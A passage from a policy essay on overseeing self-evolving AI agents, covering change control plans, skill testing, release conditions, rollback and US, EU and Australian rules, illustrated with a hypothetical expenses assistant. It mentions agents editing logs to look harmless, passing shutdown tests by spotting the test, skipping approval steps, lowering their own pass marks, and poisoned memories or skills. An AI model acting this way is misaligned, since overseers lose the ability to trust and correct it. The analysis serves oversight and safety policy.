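
*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A description like "the agent may improve its procedures" would cover almost anything, while "the agent may reorder these six questions" would exclude most of what an agent could usefully learn. For many high-risk systems, including this one, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so it would judge whether its own description was precise enough. An FDA plan, by contrast,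 has to satisfy the agency's reviewers.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that stay frozen after approval, and left learning in operation for later work. A manufacturer could still retrain a model on the ground, but the result would be a change to an approved design. A developer could treat an agent the same way by letting it collect experience for a quarter, then adding the lessons to a new version that testers would examine before anyone used it. Every test result would then apply to the agent in use, but an assistant told its user's cost centre couldn't remember it until the next quarter.

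### Tools that nobody listed

A developer can't easily list the planned changes for an agent that writes its own tools. The expenses assistant might write a skill for reading Polish rail tickets, which no developer would have thought to list. The developer could instead list limits that every new skill must respect, such as which systems it can use, whose records it can read and how much money it can move. The FDA's suggestion of boundaries for automatic updates is similar, but a regulator who accepted such limits would be approving a range of possible agents rather than a set of known changes.

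Testing also becomes harder. Every version of Fibresolve has to meet the same two targets, but a skill for Polish tickets needs new tests of whether the assistant reads them correctly. Some tests can stay the same, such as whether the assistant ever files a claim without approval. A plan for an agent can therefore specify more about what must never change than about how well each new skill should work.

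Medical change control plans also depend on a stable intended use, and the FDA expects every listed change to stay within it. The expenses assistant has a stable use, but a general assistant that books travel, answers email and writes code hardly has one. Its plan would either permit nearly everything or require a new review every week. Change control plans are therefore a reasonable model for agents with a narrow job, but not yet for general ones.

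### A plan for the expenses assistant

The expenses assistant isn't a medical device and probably wouldn't be high-risk under the AI Act, so neither law would require a plan for it. But suppose a reviewer approved it with three rules: it may add memories freely, may add skills only after they pass tests, and must never widen its own permissions. Software that the assistant can't edit enforces all three.

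Adding memories freely is safe only if a memory can inform the assistant without authorising anything. Chen and colleagues suggest giving each stored item a level of influence. At the lowest level, the agent can only see the item. At higher levels, the item can shape a plan, fill in part of a tool call or authorise an action. For example, the assistant could use a remembered cost centre to fill in a field on the claim form, but it couldn't waive a receipt based on a memory that small claims don't need one.

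There is some evidence that labels recording the authority of each stored item can prevent unauthorised actions. In the AuthMem-Bench benchmark, they cut these actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases. The agents completed about 40% of the authorised tasks with or without the labels. The result comes from one selected set-up and doesn't show whether anyone could repair a memory that already had the wrong label.

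Before a skill goes into use, the software would run the assistant with and without it on the same fixed cases. If an update widened access, dropped a confirmation or weakened refusals, Chen and colleagues would restrict it, quarantine it or refer it to a person, even if it did the job better. They would compare usefulness only among updates that passed this check. The tests have to include the skills already installed, because two skills that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

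*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for testing skills first. Its system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. On average, more than 20% of the first drafts of these safety checks contained security weaknesses. A separate auditing agent reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with another. But a language model judged which programs were still weak, and it may have missed some. Even at 8.20%, a library of 60 programs would contain about five weak ones.

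The plan could also require that each skill be supported by evidence from more than one source. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker supplied three of the 30 task records that an agent distilled into skills. A rule that rejected skills supported by only one group of sources blocked all 25 of the attacker's skills. However, the experimenters assumed that the software could tell the groups apart, and several attackers working together might get around the rule.

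The survey describes a formal permission scheme in which the user sets a ceiling on the agent's authority when granting it. The agent's authority can later shrink, but no evidence the agent produces can raise the ceiling. The proof of this assumes that every action passes through the check and that the check correctly identifies what the action will do. A process for approving exceptions could still fail. In another study in the survey, automatic reviewers recognised that an action was high-risk but approved it because the surrounding software had presented an attacker's text as the user's wishes.

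The table applies the plan to six changes.

| What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|
| Remembers its user's cost centre | Goes ahead |
| Writes a skill for reading Polish rail tickets | Goes ahead if it passes the tests |
| Writes a faster filing skill that skips the manager's approval | Fails the tests and stays out of use |
| Writes a skill that pays for trips with the company card | Back to review, because it needs a new permission |
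| Ranks colleagues by spending, using claims it can already read | Back to review, because this is a new purpose |
| Lowers the pass mark for new skills | Back to review, because this changes the plan |

The company card is the clearest case because the skill would let an assistant approved only to ask for money spend it. None of the original tests covers a payment to the wrong hotel. Even if the skill worked perfectly and saved everyone time, the developer would have to submit the new permission with its own tests and a revised impact assessment, just as the manufacturer would for the monitor's new ability to predict.

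The spending league table is harder to catch because it needs no new permission, so it would pass all three rules. The plan also needs a statement of what the assistant is for. Software can check whether a skill calls the payment system, but it can't easily decide whether a report on colleagues' spending is part of filing expenses. A person would have to review borderline cases.

The whole assistant should also go back to review if its decisions on the fixed cases differ too much from the original version's, even if every new skill has passed its own test.

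### Conditions for release

A plan's value depends on the controls that enforce it. Rana and Singh propose conditions that regulators could attach to the release of high-impact agents. They don't explain how to check whether these conditions are met, so the checks below are inferences.

- Lineage records. Developers would log the versions of prompts, memories, tools, add-on weights, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. A reviewer could pick ten skills at random and trace each one back to the task that produced it. The reviewer would also try to alter the log from the agent's own account. MJ Rathbun's instructions file had no such history.
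- Signed and revocable variants. A digital signature shows that an approved party released a version and that nobody has altered it since. The reviewer could change one line of a skill and check that the software refuses to load it, then revoke a version and time how long its copies keep running. It is essential to find out who holds the signing key, because an agent that can sign its own changes can approve them too.
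- No autonomous cloud acquisition. The agent must not rent computers for itself. The reviewer would look for payment details and cloud credentials within its reach, and give it a slow job alongside an imitation cloud account to see whether it opens one.
- No unsupervised self-deployment. The reviewer would list every route by which a new version can go into use, and confirm that the agent can't complete any of them alone. Rana and Singh don't define deployment. If a new skill counts as one, a person would have to approve each skill, and automatic tests wouldn't be enough.
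- Sandboxed execution. The agent's code should run in an isolated environment. The expenses assistant has to reach the claims portal, so its sandbox needs at least one opening. The reviewer would check what can pass through that opening, and try to reach other systems from inside.
- Independent logging of high-risk tool calls. The log should be on a system that the agent can't write to. A reviewer could compare a month of logged claims with the portal's own records and look for gaps. In AISI's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so its own account of events wouldn't have been enough.
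- Prespecified shutdown tests. Rana and Singh want these to verify corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown, under conditions unlike those of its training. The reviewer would write down in advance what counts as a pass, then stop the agent halfway through an unfamiliar job. Its sub-agents and scheduled tasks should stop too.

These conditions are most effective for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, since the owner of a downloaded copy can remove the signature check and the logging. The shutdown test is also the test an agent could most easily pass by recognising that it is being tested.

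### Why rollback is hard

Revoking a bad version stops it from running but doesn't undo what it has already done. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. This can be as simple as reinstalling the old software on a locked device, but it is much harder for an agent that builds new memories and skills from old ones.

Suppose in March the expenses assistant saves a memory that the manager approves trips by telephone. It uses the memory to write a skill with no approval step, and adds a line to its summary of the user's preferences. It then publishes the skill, and four colleagues' assistants download it. In June, someone notices and deletes the memory. All five assistants continue to file claims without approval, because deleting the memory doesn't change the skill.

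The developer could restore the original assistant to its state in February. That would remove the skill and the summary, along with three months of useful memories. It wouldn't affect the four other assistants or recover any money the employer had paid out.

A more selective repair would first quarantine the memory and record everything that came from it. Chen and colleagues put these steps before deletion, because deletion can destroy evidence that investigators need. Their search has to include summaries, search indexes, skills, workflow rules, permissions, saved plans and shared files. They would then repair and retest what they found, and report any places they couldn't inspect.

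Even a careful report can overstate how much was repaired, because investigators can measure repairs only to the items they found. If 20 items came from the memory and investigators found and repaired 12, they would calculate a success rate of 100% (12/12). The true rate would be 60% (12/20), but they wouldn't know about the other eight.

Lineage records make the search easier, but they can't always show which memories influenced a skill. When the assistant writes a skill, its prompt might contain 300 memories. If the log lists only the memories that the assistant cites, it may miss one that influenced the skill. If the log lists all 300, deleting any one of them would be a reason to retest the skill, and soon nearly every skill would need retesting.

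Chen and colleagues' survey, dated 2 October 2026, concludes that there is little evidence on repairing derived items or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Most of the work they reviewed is about keeping bad content out of storage, or stopping the agent from retrieving or acting on it.

In tests with two skill-learning systems, agents never retrieved a skill again after SafeEvolve had retired it. This is direct evidence that a developer can withdraw a skill, but the experiment didn't trace everything the agents had derived from it. The EVOMAL study proposes a quarantine in which agents can retrieve only signed skills. If nobody forges a signature, a bad skill can't come back through the library. However, the quarantine doesn't repair skills that agents have already derived from the bad skill, or prevent harm the first time an agent uses it.

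Until there is better evidence, a change control plan shouldn't rely on rollback for anything that spreads or can't be reversed. The expenses assistant could keep each new skill private for a month and get a person's approval before sharing it. If someone withdrew a memory, every skill with a recorded link to it would stop working until the skill passed its tests again. Users would also need a way to challenge a memory, because the employee whose claims go wrong may notice the problem before the developer does. The assistant would be unable to act on the challenged memory while someone investigates.

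## Who would review, and with what powers

Someone has to approve a change control plan and decide what happens when an agent goes beyond it. That could be the agent's developer, an outside evaluator paid by the developer, or a public body that can refuse permission. They differ in how much of the agent they can see, how much they depend on its developer, and what they can stop.

### The possible reviewers

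The developer has the best access, since it can read the model's weights, the code and the logs, and it can also call off a release. But it makes money from releasing the agent. An agent may also have several developers. The expenses assistant, for example, might combine one company's model with another's scaffold and keep its memories on the employer's servers. The company that tested the model would then never see those memories, which are the part that changes.

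An outside evaluator has less to gain from a release, but it sees only what its contract allows, and it may lose the next contract if its report is critical. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, tries to address both problems. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to hire an auditor every year. Those that spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier.

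The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, explains how the auditor and the verifier differ. The auditor certifies only that a developer follows its own published safety framework, so it would have to pass a company that followed a poor one. The verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. It can inspect the company's full operations and records, and it reports to the government and the developer at the same time every six months, so the developer can't hide bad findings.

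A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for faults, though some might protect themselves by reporting every conceivable one. The bill defines safeguards as "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one, and the verifier would have to estimate benefits that the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

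Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI pledged the same. An Australian parliamentary committee also wants them to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Embedding suits self-evolving agents better than an annual visit, because an evaluator who is there every week can compare an agent with its earlier versions. But evaluators may grow close to the people they work beside, and access alone doesn't let them stop a release.

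Only a public body can refuse permission with the force of law, and it needs skilled staff to do it well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving nearly all its duties to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, without any funding. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that when Australia announced its own regulator, the country's professional body for technology workers asked where the qualified testers would come from.

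A public body may also be independent of companies but not of politicians. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that staff at the US Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

For a self-evolving agent, it would make sense to divide the work. The developer would run the frequent tests, because nobody else could keep up with the changes. An embedded evaluator would check how the developer ran them, and a public body would decide on new permissions and purposes.

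### What applies in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

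According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts companies under the law to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the means to check. The law was meant to produce evidence for later rules, so it doesn't require anyone to get permission first. The report adds that California still has to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

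New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. Carnegie counts Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. Representative Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act.

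The EU has stronger powers. The AI Act's duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mills reports that the Commission's access can extend to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

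The AI Act comes closest to recognising agents that change. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use when deciding whether the stricter rules apply. Under the voluntary code of practice, providers should consider whether a model can replicate or improve itself. These are properties of the model when it is assessed, not of the memories an agent builds up later.

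US federal review is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models qualify. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that says the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns mount* reported that the administration had finished the testing framework in August but had not published it.

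On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and it isn't legally enforceable.

| Measure | Before release | Internal use | Memory and self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer publishes a report by the time of release | Large developers must manage the risks and send summaries to the state | Counts only if it makes the model "substantially modified" |
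| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| EU AI Act | Provider tests the model and reduces risks, without needing approval | Partly covered, but purely internal use can fall outside | Learning ability and tool use can bring a model under stricter rules |
| US executive order | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Not covered | Not considered, since the threshold measures cyber abilities |
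| White House Accord | No legal duty | Depends on each company's controls | Depends on each company's controls |
| Embedded evaluators | No legal duty | Evaluators could observe it | Evaluators could observe it |

SB 53 lets large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model is substantially modified. A company could reasonably say that a new memory feature counts as a substantial modification, or that it doesn't, because the weights are the same.

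None of these measures would require anyone to review the expenses assistant after it had taught itself to skip the manager's approval. The laws apply to the model's developer, not to the employer that added the memory. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Saving a memory involves no training, so it wouldn't meet that threshold. The employer would still have to obey general laws, such as those on data protection, but complying with them doesn't amount to a safety review of the agent.

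### Proposals to test first

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, resembles a licensing law. It would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

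But the bill doesn't require developers to get approval. A developer has to take part in the evaluation and supply what the department asks for, and receives a formal report on the risks. Nothing in the text requires the report to be favourable, or even testing to finish before release. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements.

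The bill defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, which excludes internal use. The duty to participate can begin before deployment, since it covers companies that have taken steps to start a training run. The bill gives more weight to self-modification than existing laws do. Its tests would check for "loss-of-control scenarios", which include an AI system altering its operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation. An agent that lowered the pass mark for its own skills would count. Many ordinary software faults would count too, because the definition also includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions.

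LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, shows that the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day the senators introduced it, and lists no later action. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

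The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July 2026, would also let developers release models without prior approval. A developer would publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified model. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

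The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, that requires a new risk assessment. Switching on persistent memory for millions of users could qualify. A skill that one user's agent writes for itself probably wouldn't, because the developer hasn't changed how it deploys the model. The harm that would trigger an emergency order is at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and most failures seen in persistent agents would fall far short of that.

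Trahan has been rewriting the bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would also override only weaker state laws, whereas the July version would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. A separate proposal from Representative Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much AI contributes to building new models. This would help a regulator notice self-improvement inside a company but wouldn't require the company to stop.

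Senate negotiators discussed stronger powers in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). These would have let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The government could also have blocked the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. Trump suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

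Australia's plan is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies, after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include allowing independent evaluation, managing serious risks and rapidly reporting incidents. A new regulator would enforce them. The announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for which companies the law would cover. In July, the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

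Headlines about "mandatory evaluation" in Australia leave it unclear whether evaluation would happen before release, since a company could "allow" an evaluation a month afterwards. The rules may also cover internal use, because the security controls would apply at every stage of development and deployment. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* adds that companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", which could include an agent that had changed itself for the worse. The announcement doesn't mention memory.

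### Agents built from open parts

A person can build a persistent agent without any company releasing one. A hobbyist could download an open-weight model, put it in OpenClaw, add a dozen skills from a public library and run everything on a rented server. Reviewers could check the model, the skills, the server or the published research behind them, but none of these checks would examine the finished agent.

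The release of an open-weight model is the last moment when one organisation controls every copy. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. Testers could try the model in common scaffolds with a full memory and check how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, but they would still miss anything a hobbyist adds later.

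Both bills would also exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Small models may be enough for some harmful purposes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) examines agents that break into computer systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. Until recently such agents needed the most advanced models, but the paper cites research in which small models achieved competitive results.

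A website that hosts code or skills could scan uploads, require signatures and withdraw a bad skill from everyone who had downloaded it. This might have contained the faulty expenses skill that spread to four other assistants. But a scanner can miss a lot, as the one built into a Hermes agent did, and checking skills one at a time won't reveal those that are unsafe only in combination. A skill that an agent writes for its own use never goes through the website. Refusing to host scaffolds would be excessive, because hobbyists and hospitals use the same memory software as fraudsters.

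Cloud companies could identify their customers and shut down an agent that was causing harm. No other check here can stop an agent that is already running. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have given an AI Safety Review Office oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would direct the Department of Energy to propose automatic monitoring of cloud computing. But a cloud company may see only processor use and encrypted traffic. These look much the same whether an agent is filing expenses or harassing somebody. The company would also miss a small model running on a hobbyist's own computer.

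If the agent instead calls a model on a company's servers, that company can read the requests and close the account. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, which shows the weakness of relying on companies to do this.

The last possible check is on publication. Biologists have procedures for reviewing research that could help someone make a weapon. Happe and colleagues suggest that similar boards could assess research on attack agents before it is published. They also suggest that a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should stay in an isolated environment. Such boards would cover universities and perhaps companies, but not a hobbyist who posts code under an invented name. The boards also couldn't stop another team from discovering the same method.

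Publication controls can do harm too. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to the items they control. Happe and colleagues say that such controls hindered ordinary security work, including sharing vulnerabilities across borders. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to implement the original wording, and the Wassenaar countries narrowed it.

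Checks on open parts are therefore better at preventing accidents than at stopping determined people. A warning on a popular skill or a safer default in OpenClaw could protect thousands of users who mean no harm, but someone who wants a dangerous agent can remove the warning and change the default. So review matters most before a model's weights are released, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

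### Objections to prior approval

Of the objections to review, delay has most clearly affected US policy. An earlier version of the June order allowed the government 90 days to review a model. Prairie Public reports that Trump postponed signing it because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. The final version allowed 30 days. A fixed time limit answers much of this concern, since a 30-day review delays a model that takes a year to build by about 8%. But the limit needs a rule for what happens when it expires, because automatic approval would reward a developer for sending its documents late. An agent that changes every hour needs a change control plan, because time limits don't help there.

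Review also costs a small developer a larger share of its budget. A $100,000 assessment is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion on AI, but it is half the budget of a start-up that spends $200,000 a year. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory pre-release reviews would favour large firms and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a trade group's chief executive told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most.

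The group has also estimated that a single national rulebook would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The estimate also compares one set of rules with many, so it doesn't measure the cost of review.

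The FRONTIER Act uses high spending thresholds to exempt small developers from its heaviest duties. That protects start-ups, but it also exempts a ten-person company whose persistent agent handles other people's money. It would be better to base the review on what an agent can do. A public body could publish free standard tests for low-risk agents, and require an outside assessment only when an agent can make payments, publish material about named people or copy itself. Small developers would still bear some cost, but a company probably shouldn't let an agent make payments if it can't afford to test how the agent handles them.

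Critics fear that companies or the government could use regulation for their own ends. Hawley fears that companies will write their own rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a hearing at which he rejected giving them any role in writing the regulations. Others fear that a government will use its power to punish companies it dislikes. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an analyst at the Cato Institute warns that even the voluntary order could be used this way. The article adds that the Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court.

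Both dangers are real, and giving a body the power to refuse would make the second one worse. Procedures can limit both. Reviewers should publish their criteria and give written reasons for each refusal, and developers should be able to appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for emergency orders and let developers appeal them in court. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission, because employees are often the first to know when a developer has left problems out of what it shows reviewers.

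Poor tests can also give false assurance, which could do more harm than no review if it persuaded a benefits office to stop watching its agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on an OpenAI proposal for national rules, including compulsory testing. Its main criticism is that the most important requirements depend on things that don't exist yet and will take years to build, such as measures of recursive self-improvement and a body of certified assessors.

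This is a good argument against a certificate that simply calls an agent safe. It is a weaker argument against compulsory testing, because failing a test can reveal a real fault even if passing proves little. A reviewer could report the version tested, its permissions, the tests run, and the date or number of updates after which the result expires. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's lack of a pass mark is partly an advantage, because the government could collect evidence for a few years before deciding what result should prevent a release. However, the bill would give it no power to stop a model that did badly.

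The case for early release is harder to rebut for self-evolving agents than for fixed software, because nobody can foresee everything the agents will learn. OpenAI favours releasing systems in stages. Hawley proposes another alternative to prior approval, making companies and users liable when they design or deploy agents recklessly. Companies could then release quickly but would pay for the damage.

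Both ideas work best when people can trace and repair the harm. Liability would do little against an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's, or a small company that can't pay for what its agent did. Staged release can be part of a review. A regulator might approve an agent for 50 volunteers, then for 5,000 users, and require the developer to show at each stage what the agent had learned and whether the developer could undo it. Models with open weights can't go through these stages. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, the leading advocate of learning from use, also wants government testing of the most powerful models before release.
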